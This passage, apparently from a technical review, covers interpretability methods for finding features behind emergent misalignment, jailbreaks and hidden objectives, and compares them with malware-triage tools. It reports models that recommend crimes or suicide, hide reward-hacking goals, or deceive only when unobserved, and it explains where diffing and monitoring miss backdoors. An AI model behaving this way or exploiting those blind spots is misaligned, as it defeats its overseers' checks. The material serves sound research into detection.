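The first two groups are strong evidence that attribution can find small sets of neurons that matter for safety. The labels are less reliable. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what the names suggest. Arora and colleagues think the third group supports following instructions in general, so switching it off may prevent the chosen behaviour only by disrupting the model more broadly. The measured effects are therefore a better guide than the labels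 for deciding what to change.

### Does the ranking hold for other prompts?

Attribution explains one answer to one prompt, so another prompt may give a different ranking. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, although one might expect a feature for saying "during" to be.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how consistently the same neurons rank highest across examples of a task. They used six tasks and five models, with 1,000 examples of each task, and kept the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution for each example. In a typical example, only about 4% of the kept neurons were also kept in at least half of the task's examples. In a smaller test with features from a sparse autoencoder, the sets were only slightly more consistent.

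Switching off the neurons that did recur reduced accuracy on their own task by about 29 percentage points more than switching off those that recurred for another task. Larger units (whole attention heads and MLPs) recurred reliably, but with one attribution method, switching off a task's own set did hardly more damage than switching off another task's. A researcher who wants features specific to a behaviour should therefore rank them over many examples and expect that most features on each example's list will not recur.

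Other results suggest a stable core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models build internal signals for toxicity, sentiment and reasoning across 100 prompts each. The graphs shared a core of features, most clearly for toxicity and sentiment, but differed outside it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording an instruction changed the graph about as much as drawing a new sample of examples. In one case, the original and reworded versions shared about 75% of their connections, compared with less than 5% expected by chance. These tests varied the wording within a known task, so they don't show that the same features would matter in untested situations.

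The ranking also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with the method from *RelP* on whole attention heads and MLPs, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Attribution is therefore best used to make a shortlist, which the researcher then tests by ablation or steering.

### Compared with which answer?

The ranking also depends on the answer used for comparison. A feature that raises the scores of Sacramento and Albany equally has no effect on their difference, so its attribution is zero even if the model needs it to answer. Templeton and colleagues found that some comparisons picked out features for trivia questions or places in general. They suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city instead of continuing with something pointless such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played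 basketball".

The choice of comparison determines which question a ranking answers. Comparing Sacramento with Albany helps explain why the model chose that city, while comparing Sacramento with the average of all tokens also helps explain why the model named a city. Both rankings are valid, but a researcher has to state which question each one answers. A dangerous answer could be compared with a refusal or with a safe and helpful reply. Comparing it with a refusal would favour features involved in refusing, while comparing it with a safe reply might favour features for the dangerous content itself. The pairs used by Dupre la Tour and Mossing make this choice explicit, because both answers come from the same model and prompt.

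### Features that match a concept but never fire

A feature can also point in exactly the right direction and still have no effect when its concept appears. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a tiny artificial network whose true features were known. The network represented 22 of them well, and Bal matched each of these to the dictionary feature with the most similar direction. A match counted as *causally inert* if the dictionary feature never fired in 500 samples that contained the true feature. Ablating the dictionary feature has no effect on those samples because it is already off.

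In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inert, but that count includes matches with low similarity. In a later run with stricter controls, Bal counted only matches with a similarity of at least 0.90, and found that 3 of 18 were inert in the poor dictionary and 2 of 22 in a good one. In a published dictionary for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 everyday concepts had a match above a lower similarity threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven was inert. These samples are too small to estimate how common the problem is in large models.

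The two inert matches in the good dictionary had similarities above 0.999. In each case, the network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line, but the dictionary had learned only one feature for that line, which fired for one of the network's features and not the other. Both counted as found because the similarity score ignored the sign.

A feature that is inert in this sense could still help someone steer a model, though it would be useless as a warning signal. When Bal pushed the activity along the silent direction with the correct sign, the intended output rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

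This is a stronger objection to selecting features by similarity than to selecting them by effect. Standard attribution multiplies by the feature's activity, so an inactive feature scores zero and isn't shortlisted. The researcher may miss a direction that could change the behaviour. OpenAI's formula might catch that direction, because it measures the model's activity along it whether or not the dictionary feature fires. A researcher who finds a feature this way would still have to run it on text containing the concept before using it as a monitor. Bal's check for firing needs only one batch of examples.

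## Ranking by difference from a normal reference

Ranking by effect requires an example of the behaviour being explained. An analyst without one can compare the program or network with a trusted reference and study the differences. This is called *selection by difference*, and its results depend on what the analyst treats as normal.

The reference can be a population of normal items, such as thousands of harmless programs, or an earlier version of the same item. An analyst who compared xz 5.6.1 with a release from before the backdoor would find the inserted functions among the changes. Comparison with a population flags harmless code that is rare and misses harmful code that looks ordinary. Comparison with an earlier version flags harmless updates and misses any problem the earlier version already had.

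### Code that does not resemble harmless programs

*DeepReflect* (Downing, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that learns what harmless programs look like and marks the parts of a malicious program that look different. It doesn't need labelled examples of malicious functions, which are scarce.

The tool turns a program into a table with one row for each basic block, up to 20,000 rows. Eighteen numbers describe each block. Two describe its position in the program's flow of control, six count types of instruction such as bit shifts, and ten count calls to Windows by purpose, such as file or network access. The team trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on the tables of harmless programs only. It should therefore reproduce familiar kinds of code well and unfamiliar kinds badly. The error for one block is

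error = (1/18) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where xⱼ is one of the block's 18 numbers and x̂ⱼ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the error exceeds a threshold, the tool marks the block, and the analyst reads the functions that contain marked blocks. Interpretability researchers study the features of a sparse autoencoder and would like its reconstruction error to be zero. Here the error does the selecting.

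DeepReflect also groups similar marked functions from different programs. When an analyst labels one function, the tool can suggest the same label for others in its group.

On average, the tool reduced the number of functions to read by 85%, which would leave about 46 of the 304 functions in the median program. In a separate test on three malicious programs, it found 80% of the malicious functions, compared with 43% for capa, the rule-based tool described earlier. If both figures held for the same program, an analyst would find 80% of the malicious functions by reading 15% of its functions, about five times as many as by reading the same number at random.

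The 80% recall is weaker evidence than it looks. The team knew from the source code of the three programs which functions were malicious, and they set a separate threshold for each program to reach 80%, which an analyst with an unknown program can't do. A fairer test would have set one threshold on some programs and measured recall on others. The team also couldn't locate 14% to 30% of the malicious functions in the compiled programs and counted them as harmless, so the 80% applies only to the functions they located.

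DeepReflect marked a function that recorded the victim's keystrokes. Capa had no recognisable calls to match in that function, because the program looked up the necessary Windows functions while running. DeepReflect missed another function, which sent files to the attackers' server. A simpler comparison looked up each function in a database of about a million harmless ones, on the assumption that malicious functions would have no close match. It did badly on the same three programs.

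The ranking depends on which harmless programs are used for comparison. Downing and colleagues downloaded theirs from the software site CNET and kept 23,307 after unpacking and filtering. They counted a program as harmless if fewer than three antivirus companies had flagged it. They point out that a collection without any networking software would make all network code look suspicious. A collection that included remote-desktop software might make the tool overlook malware that takes control of computers in the same way.

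The team also tried to fool the tool by inserting harmless code into 12 malicious functions. This did not consistently hide them, and code that handled files sometimes made a function look even stranger. Downing and colleagues are still certain that a determined attacker could evade the tool.

### A model before and after fine-tuning

A population of harmless networks would be harder to use as a reference, because separately trained models don't share a set of features. A fine-tuned model and its original are much more alike, so researchers can often use one dictionary for both and compare them by model diffing.

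Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

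The team had a dictionary of 2.1 million features for a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and calculated for each feature

Δᵢ = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most, about 0.05% of the dictionary. They then raised each of these features in the original GPT-4o and measured how often its answers became misaligned. For the most promising features, they used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. Ten features remained, and turning these down in the misaligned models also reduced misalignment.

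Each feature's number in the study is its rank in the list of increases, so readers can work out how many of the ten a search of fewer features would have found.

| Features tested, from the top of the list | How many of the final ten they include |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 300 | 7 |
| 600 | 10 |

Forty features picked at random from 2.1 million would almost certainly have included none of the ten, so the ranking helped a lot. But it was only a rough guide to which features mattered. The feature with the strongest effect was tenth on the list, and none of the nine above it reached the final set. As with the attribution shortlist, nobody tested the features left out.

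Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Raising it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. According to OpenAI, lowering it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The change in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every well-behaved one.

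Six of the other nine features had some connection with sarcasm. Raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas raising a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Testing for only one kind of misbehaviour could therefore rule out a feature that contributes to another.

### Changes that any fine-tuning might cause

Other researchers repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. From dictionaries of 131,072 features, they took the 200 whose directions best matched the average change in the model's activity. These included features for villains, cruelty and psychological manipulation. In each model, switching off ten hand-picked features in a single layer made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them.

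Many of the same features also rose in a model trained on good medical advice, though usually by less. An increase in a "villain" feature is therefore weak evidence of harmful training unless the researcher knows how much harmless training would have raised it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a comparison that takes this into account. Its reference is a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so the change becomes

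Δᵢ = average activity in the misaligned model − average activity in the harmless one

Suppose fine-tuning on any medical text raises a feature for drug names from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also raises a villain feature from 0 to 2, while good advice raises it only to 0.5. If we compare the model fine-tuned on bad advice with the original model, the drug feature differs by 4 and the villain feature by 2, so the drug feature ranks higher. If we compare it with the model fine-tuned on good advice, the differences are 0 and 1.5, so the villain feature ranks higher. The researchers took the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each field, then reviewed the feature descriptions by hand.

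When researchers retrain the dictionary along with the model, a feature may also appear in the new dictionary only because the text is different. *Stage-wise* diffing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews, separates the effect of the new text from the effect of changes in the model. Researchers start with a dictionary for the original model and continue training it in three settings: the original model with the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model with the original data, and the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Features found only in the last setting probably came from fine-tuning.

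The number of changed features can also exaggerate how much the model has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) followed models through four fine-tuning tasks. The models' raw activity barely changed, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.96. But the feature activities changed substantially, especially in deeper layers, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features alike. One possible reason is that a feature switches on only when its input passes a threshold, so a tiny shift can turn it on or off without making much difference to the model.

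### Does the biggest change have the biggest effect?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested how much ranking features by change achieves on its own. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give wrong financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. They then selected 500 features from a dictionary of about 131,000: the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.

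They then steered each of the 500 in both models. If a feature had risen during fine-tuning, they raised it in the original model and lowered it in the misaligned one. For a feature that had fallen, they did the opposite. Its score was

score = increase in misalignment in the original model + decrease in misalignment in the misaligned model

A feature that raised misalignment from 0% to 20% in the original model and lowered it from 40% to 25% in the misaligned model would score 35 points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then ran a finer test on the best 40 features from each group to find the strongest steering each allowed with no more than 10% incoherent answers. They kept 20 features.

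To find out whether these features mattered during training, they fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

penalty = Σ ReLU(fᵢ − fᵢ⁰)² over features that had risen + Σ ReLU(fᵢ⁰ − fᵢ)² over features that had fallen

fᵢ is the feature's activity in the model during training, and fᵢ⁰ is its activity in an unchanged copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the direction linked to misalignment. With the features found in the financial model, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models became about 4% worse at the narrow task. The researchers measured misalignment on 29 prompts they had not used to choose the features.

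They repeated the experiment with 20 random features, and misalignment did not fall at all. Using the 20 features with the largest changes reduced it somewhat, but much less than using the 20 that had passed the steering tests. The size of the change is useful for making a shortlist, but many of the features on it changed without causing the behaviour. OpenAI's later comparison, in which attribution produced the better shortlist, is consistent with this.

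Even the tested set of 20 features was incomplete. Penalizing those features reduced misalignment at first, but it gradually returned when the researchers trained the model for longer. A new search found other features in the same layer that could also cause misalignment, and penalizing both sets together kept it lower.

### Building the comparison into the dictionary

A dictionary trained only on the original model may have no feature for something that fine-tuning added. A *crosscoder* avoids this because researchers train it on both models at once. Each of its features has one activity but two directions, d for the original model and d′ for the fine-tuned one. Their relative length shows which model uses the feature more:

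r = ‖d′‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

Features that seem to belong to one model can be artefacts of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues, in their review of superposition, report that such features fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many mix several concepts. An artificial test reproduced the difference when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true factors, but not when it had 4,096 features for 450. Too small a dictionary may therefore produce broad features that look like differences between the models.

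Crosscoders can also miss small changes, because they learn to reconstruct all of the two models' activity and a narrow change contributes little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a second goal of reconstructing the difference between the two models' activity. They reserved 20% of the features for what the models share and allowed only the other 80% to account for the difference. They also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all the answers, which made the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

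The team applied the method to ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk or fault, such as a false belief about baking. They ranked the features by relative length, studied the top three for each model and tested them by steering. For all ten models, they found at least one feature that affected the planted behaviour. Earlier crosscoders succeeded with about half the models, and the best one succeeded with six. Three features also take far less work to check than the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues steered.

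Kassem and colleagues report no false positives in this comparison, but they count a false positive when a method finds no usable feature for a model, which most people would call a miss. Usually only the top feature of the three shortlisted affected the behaviour, so a typical shortlist contained two false positives in the ordinary sense, though a list this short takes little work to check.

To check for false alarms, the team also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative lengths of the features that could account for differences all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these features stood out or had a systematic effect. This is good evidence that the method doesn't invent differences. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version of it would be a harder test, because the method would find real differences and someone would have to judge which ones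 mattered.

### Features that become weaker

Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they increased. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), which trains a model that handles images to be more cautious, likewise concentrates on the 1,000 features that increased most. A model can also misbehave because something that normally prevents bad behaviour has weakened, although looking for increases seems natural when searching for a cause.

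In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* returned to the misaligned versions of GPT-4o and examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Raising some of them made the models behave well. Raising the feature that had fallen most had the strongest effect, bringing misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping incoherent answers below 1%.

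GPT-5 described the web pages that most activated this feature as instructional, explanatory content, so a search of the labels would probably have missed it too. In chats, the feature was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and OpenAI concluded that the feature represents the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Most of the other strong features concerned giving advice or answering questions, although one responded to sad news.

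Many of these features had little effect when the researchers lowered them in the original model. Losing one protective feature may not be enough to cause misalignment, although restoring it can counteract other changes. A researcher who tests only whether a feature can cause bad behaviour might therefore discard a protective one. The steering tests in *BLOCK-EM* avoid part of this problem because they also count a feature's ability to repair the misaligned model.

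The list of falling features may also have been too short. Two of the ten with the strongest effects ranked 860th and 950th, close to the cut-off at 1,000, so there could well be other features with strong effects beyond it. Among the rising features, the lowest-ranked of the final ten was 573rd.

Jailbreaks can suppress features without any change to the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. For each feature, the researchers calculated

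d = average activity on the request alone − average activity on the same words inside the jailbreak

Using only the words of the request keeps the jailbreak's text from dominating the comparison. When the researchers compared whole prompts, their defence damaged the model's general abilities more. They also removed features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflected the format of the jailbreaks. They then tested whether the remaining features changed consistently, and ranked those that passed the test by the size of their typical change relative to its variation, regardless of direction.

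In Llama 3.1 8B, all of the top 25 features were weaker during the jailbreak. The highest-ranked one fell from an average of 11.9 to 2.7, and 19 of the 25 never fired there. Someone who inspected only the features active during a jailbreak would have missed those 19, so a selector should rank decreases as well as increases. The detailed list covers only one model, so it doesn't establish how often jailbreaks work this way.

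### Looking for trouble during training

A developer has earlier versions of its own model, so it could compare features throughout training. OpenAI proposed this as an early warning system for misalignment, and experiments by Wang and colleagues give some evidence that it could work.

In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the tests. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

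These results show that a known feature can reveal a problem before ordinary tests do. But the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already found it in models that were clearly misaligned. A developer checking a new model may not know what kind of fault to expect.

To approximate that situation, the team ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning text, without the 44 misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 could have become suspicious without having seen a misaligned answer. Confirming the suspicion by steering would still require a way to measure the bad behaviour.

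Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it easily and had a model that could grade it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the harmful change was likely to be one of the most prominent. Before release, a developer may train a model on many subjects and skills at once, so thousands of features could change for good reasons and a harmful change might rank far down the list. Longer training could also alter the model so much that a dictionary made for the original no longer fits.

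### When the reference has the same fault

Suppose a model's original training taught it to deceive users in certain situations, and later fine-tuning left this unchanged. If a feature involved in the deception has an average activity of 3 in both versions, then

Δ = 3 − 3 = 0

The feature will be near the bottom of a ranking by change, however much it contributes to the deception. A better dictionary or a larger set of prompts would not help, because both versions behave the same way. For example, the test with two identical copies of Llama would have given the same result if both copies had contained the same backdoor.

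While using a version of GPT-4o without safety training for internal tests, Wang and colleagues discovered by accident that it sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Fine-tuning this model on harmless text written by people made the problem worse. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning might reveal what amplified the behaviour, but not where it came from, because the reference, the model before fine-tuning, already had the fault.

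A hidden trigger can cause a similar failure even if the original model is clean. Unless a test prompt contains the trigger phrase, the feature that responds to it is off in both versions, and its measured change is zero. Comparing the models' weights or the directions in a crosscoder might still reveal a difference, but only if the change is large enough to stand out or the training text includes the trigger.

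An earlier version of the model can be a cleaner reference. If a fault was introduced when a developer trained the model to act as an assistant, the base model, which has learned only to predict text, doesn't have it. But the comparison then also includes everything else the model learned about being an assistant, which makes the list of differences much longer. If the fault came from the original training data, the only version without it may be too early in training to have comparable features.

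When a program has no clean earlier version, an analyst can use a population reference such as DeepReflect's. The nearest equivalent for a network is to compare it with a model someone else trained. Kassem and colleagues describe earlier work that extended crosscoders to models with different designs, where crosscoders can isolate large, stable differences in behaviour. But two models trained on similar text may have learned the same fault, just as a collection of supposedly harmless programs may contain the code an analyst wants to find.

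Comparing two inputs to the same model, as in the jailbreak study, doesn't require a clean version of the model. If the model deceives users only when the prompt contains no signs of oversight, a researcher could compare its activity on prompts with and without those signs. The fault would show up as a difference even if the model had always had it. But first the researcher has to suspect that oversight matters and find prompts on which the model behaves differently.

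## Tests of selection methods where the answer is known

In most of the network studies described so far, researchers tested only the features on a shortlist. Such a test shows how many of the chosen features were useful, but not how many useful ones the selector missed. To measure recall, a researcher needs a case where the relevant items are already known. These cases are rare, so many tests use a weaker standard. They check whether a reader who sees only the selected items reaches the known verdict on the whole program or model, such as "malware".

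A selector's score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a reader classifies 78% of programs correctly after seeing the functions a selector picked. If the same reader would get 72% right after seeing randomly chosen functions, the selector has added only six percentage points. *SoK* traces many apparent conflicts between studies of AI-assisted reverse engineering to differences in tasks, datasets, baselines and evaluation methods. A fair test therefore compares several selectors, including random choice, on the same programs and with the same reader.

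### How TRIAGE-CPG chooses functions

Sava and colleagues published such a test in November 2026. They took 1,000 Windows programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. No engine had flagged any of the 500 harmless programs, and at least ten had flagged each of the 500 malicious ones. They left out programs with one to nine detections, which probably include many of the hardest to judge. They used 200 programs to tune their selector, 200 to compare designs and 600 for a final test.

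The selector gives each function f a priority between 0 and 1:

priority(f) = 0.25 P(f) + 0.50 B(f) + 0.25 C(f)

P(f) measures how prominent the function is as a caller. It uses PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, with calls in place of links. Each function passes a share of its score to the functions that call it, so a function that calls many others scores highly.

B(f) is 1 if the function calls at least one import and sits at an edge of the program's call graph (the map of which function calls which), and 0 otherwise. A function is at an edge if no other function in the program calls it, or if it calls no other function in the program. B(f) would be 1 for a routine that only passes data to Windows, and for a starting point that calls an import directly.

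C(f) measures the length of the decompiled code on a logarithmic scale:

C(f) = log(1 + length of f) / log(1 + length of the longest function)

If the longest function has 20,000 characters, one with 200 characters gets about 0.54. The logarithm stops a few huge functions from dwarfing all the others.

With these weights, a function with B(f) = 1 scores at least 0.5, which is the most a function with B(f) = 0 can score. The formula therefore ranks all the edge functions that call imports first, and uses prominence and length mainly to order the functions within each group. Sava and colleagues chose the weights by trying 70 combinations on the tuning programs. The best combination scored 0.720 and the next three scored between 0.690 and 0.710, so the exact weights probably matter little.

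A language model reads the top 10% of functions, but at least 10 (if the program has that many) and at most 75. This is 31 functions in the median program and only 0.15% of the functions in the largest. For each function, the model notes what the code does, how suspicious it looks and the best harmless explanation for it. An AI agent can then read up to 30 more functions, following calls from one function to another. Finally, the model reviews the notes, without reading any more code, and calls the program benign, suspicious or malicious.

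### How much the choice of functions mattered

To compare selectors, Sava and colleagues turned off the agent's exploration and ran each selector on the same 200 programs with the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For this comparison, they raised the maximum number of functions from 75 to 100. They measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of malware called malicious + share of harmless programs not called malicious)

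Calling every program malicious would score 0.5, and so would calling none malicious.

| How the selector ranks functions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Out-degree (how many other functions it calls) | 0.785 |
| Priority formula | 0.775 |
| Largest code | 0.765 |
| Random choice, average of five draws | 0.724 |

With 100 malicious and 100 harmless programs, a difference of 0.01 in the score corresponds to two programs, so the three deliberate selectors are within four programs of one another. When the team ran an identical configuration three times, the score varied by 0.015, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The formula beat the average random draw by about ten programs, but individual random draws scored from 0.650 to 0.760.

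Random choice did well partly because the language model also saw information about the file, including its list of imports. In a separate test that kept the selected functions fixed, giving the model this information along with the code raised balanced accuracy from 0.670 to 0.795. The information is the same whichever functions are selected, so it probably helped every selector and narrowed the gaps between them.

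The selectors scored similarly but often picked different functions. In the median program, 33% of the formula's choices were also among the largest functions, and 23% were among those with the highest out-degree. Different parts of a program can evidently support the same verdict. Large functions, where some analysts like to start, hold more than their share of the evidence. The largest tenth of functions contained a median of 26% of a program's calls to imports.

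Reading more functions did not always help either. When the team read a fixed number from every program, balanced accuracy was 0.690 with 10 functions, rose to 0.810 with 25, and fell to 0.720 with 150. A likely reason for the drop is that every extra function is another chance to find harmless code that looks suspicious. In the full system, raising the maximum from 50 functions to 100 caught four more malicious programs but added ten false alarms.

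### Why the first pass should favour recall

With the formula, the model flagged 92 of the 100 malicious programs as malicious, but also 37 of the 100 harmless ones, which gives the score of 0.775. With functions ranked by their number of calls to imports, the model caught just as much malware but raised 49 false alarms.

Sava and colleagues then turned exploration back on to find out which of these errors the agent could correct.

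| First selection | Malicious programs missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority formula | 11 | 29 |
| Random choice (the best of the five draws) | 13 | 28 |
| Largest code | 18 | 30 |

After exploration, the three selectors had almost the same number of false alarms but differed in how much malware they missed. The system caught eight malicious programs when it started from the formula but missed them when it started from the largest functions. The reverse happened with one program. Across nine configurations with different reading budgets, exploration corrected wrong verdicts on 30 harmless programs and made correct verdicts wrong on 11. For malware, it corrected 9 verdicts and made 18 wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

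Sava and colleagues conclude that the first selection should favour recall, because the agent can clear a false alarm by reading further but rarely finds malware that the first selection missed. If a selected function deletes files, for example, the agent can read its callers and may find that it belongs to an uninstaller. But if all the selected functions look ordinary, the agent has no lead to the harmful ones.

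The evidence supports the general lesson more strongly than this particular formula, which beat the best random draw by only two malicious programs. Reading further functions at random was also about as accurate as letting the agent choose them. But the agent read fewer, stopping after an average of 5.2 extra functions, while the random versions read between 11 and 25.

The same applies to a shortlist of features when the next test takes little effort. It is reasonable to steer a few hundred features and discard most of them to find the ones that matter. But if a permissive selector flags 12,000 features for a person to check by hand, the false alarms may take up all the time available.

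### Large and packed programs

In the final test, Sava and colleagues gave eight language models the same first selection for each of 600 programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall balance. It read about 40 functions per program and called 65% of the malware malicious and 12% suspicious, clearing the other 23%. It also cleared 94% of the harmless programs. Gemma 4 26B called 88% of the malware malicious, but also 63% of the harmless programs. How readily a model called code malicious affected the results more than the choice of deliberate selector had in the earlier comparison.

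The models were less accurate on large programs. From the smallest fifth of files to the largest, the share of malware called malicious fell from 78% to 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 73% to 35% for GLM 5.2. Gemma 4 26B caught at least 80% of malware in every size group, but the share of harmless programs it wrongly called malicious rose from 27% to 83%. The limit of 75 functions probably contributed. It covers 10% of a program with 750 functions but only 1.5% of one with 5,000, so the selection can easily miss a few malicious functions in a large program.

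Packed programs pose a different problem, because a selector can rank only the functions that the decompiler recovers. Until an analyst unpacks the program, the list may contain little except the unpacking code. Harmless software uses the same packers, so the unpacking code does not show whether a program is malicious. About 31% of the test programs were packed, were protected in a similar way, or were installers carrying other files. On average across the eight models, such programs made up 19% of the malware that the models called malicious, 44% of the malware they cleared, and 61% of the malware they marked suspicious.

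A verdict of "suspicious" is useful here because the program then goes to an analyst who can unpack it or run it in a virtual machine. Improving the formula would not help until someone has unpacked or run the program. A researcher has a similar problem if a dictionary lacks the feature they are looking for.

### Why random choice would fail in a dictionary

Random choice works tolerably for detecting malware because one revealing function can be enough. If r of N items are relevant and someone reads k at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

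1 − (1 − k/N)ʳ

Each relevant item has a 1 − k/N chance of being left out, and the formula multiplies these chances together. The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| List | Relevant items | Items read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with 1,000 functions | 30 | 100 | 96% |
| Program with 1,000 functions | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| Dictionary with 12 million features | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
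| Dictionary with 12 million features | 10 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

In the first case, a reader who chooses functions at random will almost certainly see some malicious code, but will find only about three of the 30 malicious functions, a recall of 10%. That may be enough to recognise malware, but not to describe everything it does. If a program had only one malicious function, such as a small backdoor, the reader would usually miss it.

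In the last case, the researcher has read ten times as many items and still has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found anything relevant. A 95% chance would require reading about 3.1 million features, which would take one person about 260 years at ten minutes each.

The results of *TRIAGE-CPG* therefore provide little evidence about how much a selector matters in a dictionary. In a program with 30 malicious functions, even a perfect selector could raise the chance of finding one by only four percentage points. In the dictionary with ten relevant features, a selector that doubled the odds of picking each one would raise the chance only from 0.08% to 0.17%. A useful selector for a dictionary has to be hundreds or thousands of times better than random, and a test on ordinary programs cannot show whether a method is that good.

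### Models trained to follow a known rule

Nobody has a complete list of the features behind a fault in a real language model, but researchers can create a known answer by training a model to behave in a way they have chosen. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input described a case in ten fields, and each rule used between one and four of them. In one scenario, the fields included the level of oversight and whether logging was on, and the question was whether to violate a safety policy.

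An AI agent saw the model's answers to ten inputs and had to predict the model's answers to 90 others. In some runs, the agent also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs. The table shows the results for models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The last column shows how well the agent named the fields that the rule used, as a combined score for precision and recall where 100 is perfect.

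| Extra information | Correct predictions | Score for naming the right fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features with labels | 74.9% | 63.2 |
| Attribution to the input fields (*RelP*) | 79.7% | 78.4 |

Zhong and colleagues chose the features with the highest attribution from a published dictionary. The agent predicted no better with these features than without. Attributing the answer directly to the words of the input worked better, so the model's internal activity did contain useful information.

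A separate analysis helps explain why the features failed. For each field, the team added up the activity of features whose labels mentioned it, then tested whether fields with higher totals were more likely to be part of the rule. The totals predicted this no better than chance. Features about logging, for instance, may be active whenever the input mentions logging, whether or not the decision depends on it. Attribution to the input scored a field in the rule higher than a field outside it at least 79% of the time.

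Other models in the study had learned to explain their rules truthfully. For those, the agent did best when it started the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and read what followed. This raised correct predictions to 81.8%, compared with 73.0% without the explanation and 79.4% with attribution. A test of an interpretability tool therefore needs to compare it with asking the model, as well as with using no tool.

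The models were small and the rules artificial, so the results may not carry over to a large model with a complicated fault. The results are still discouraging for feature labels, because the relevant fields were few and clearly named in the input.

### The hidden-objective audit

In a real investigation, researchers don't get a list of ten possible causes. In 2025, Anthropic tested a more open-ended search by training a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four teams of researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

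People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes repeating the audit with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model.

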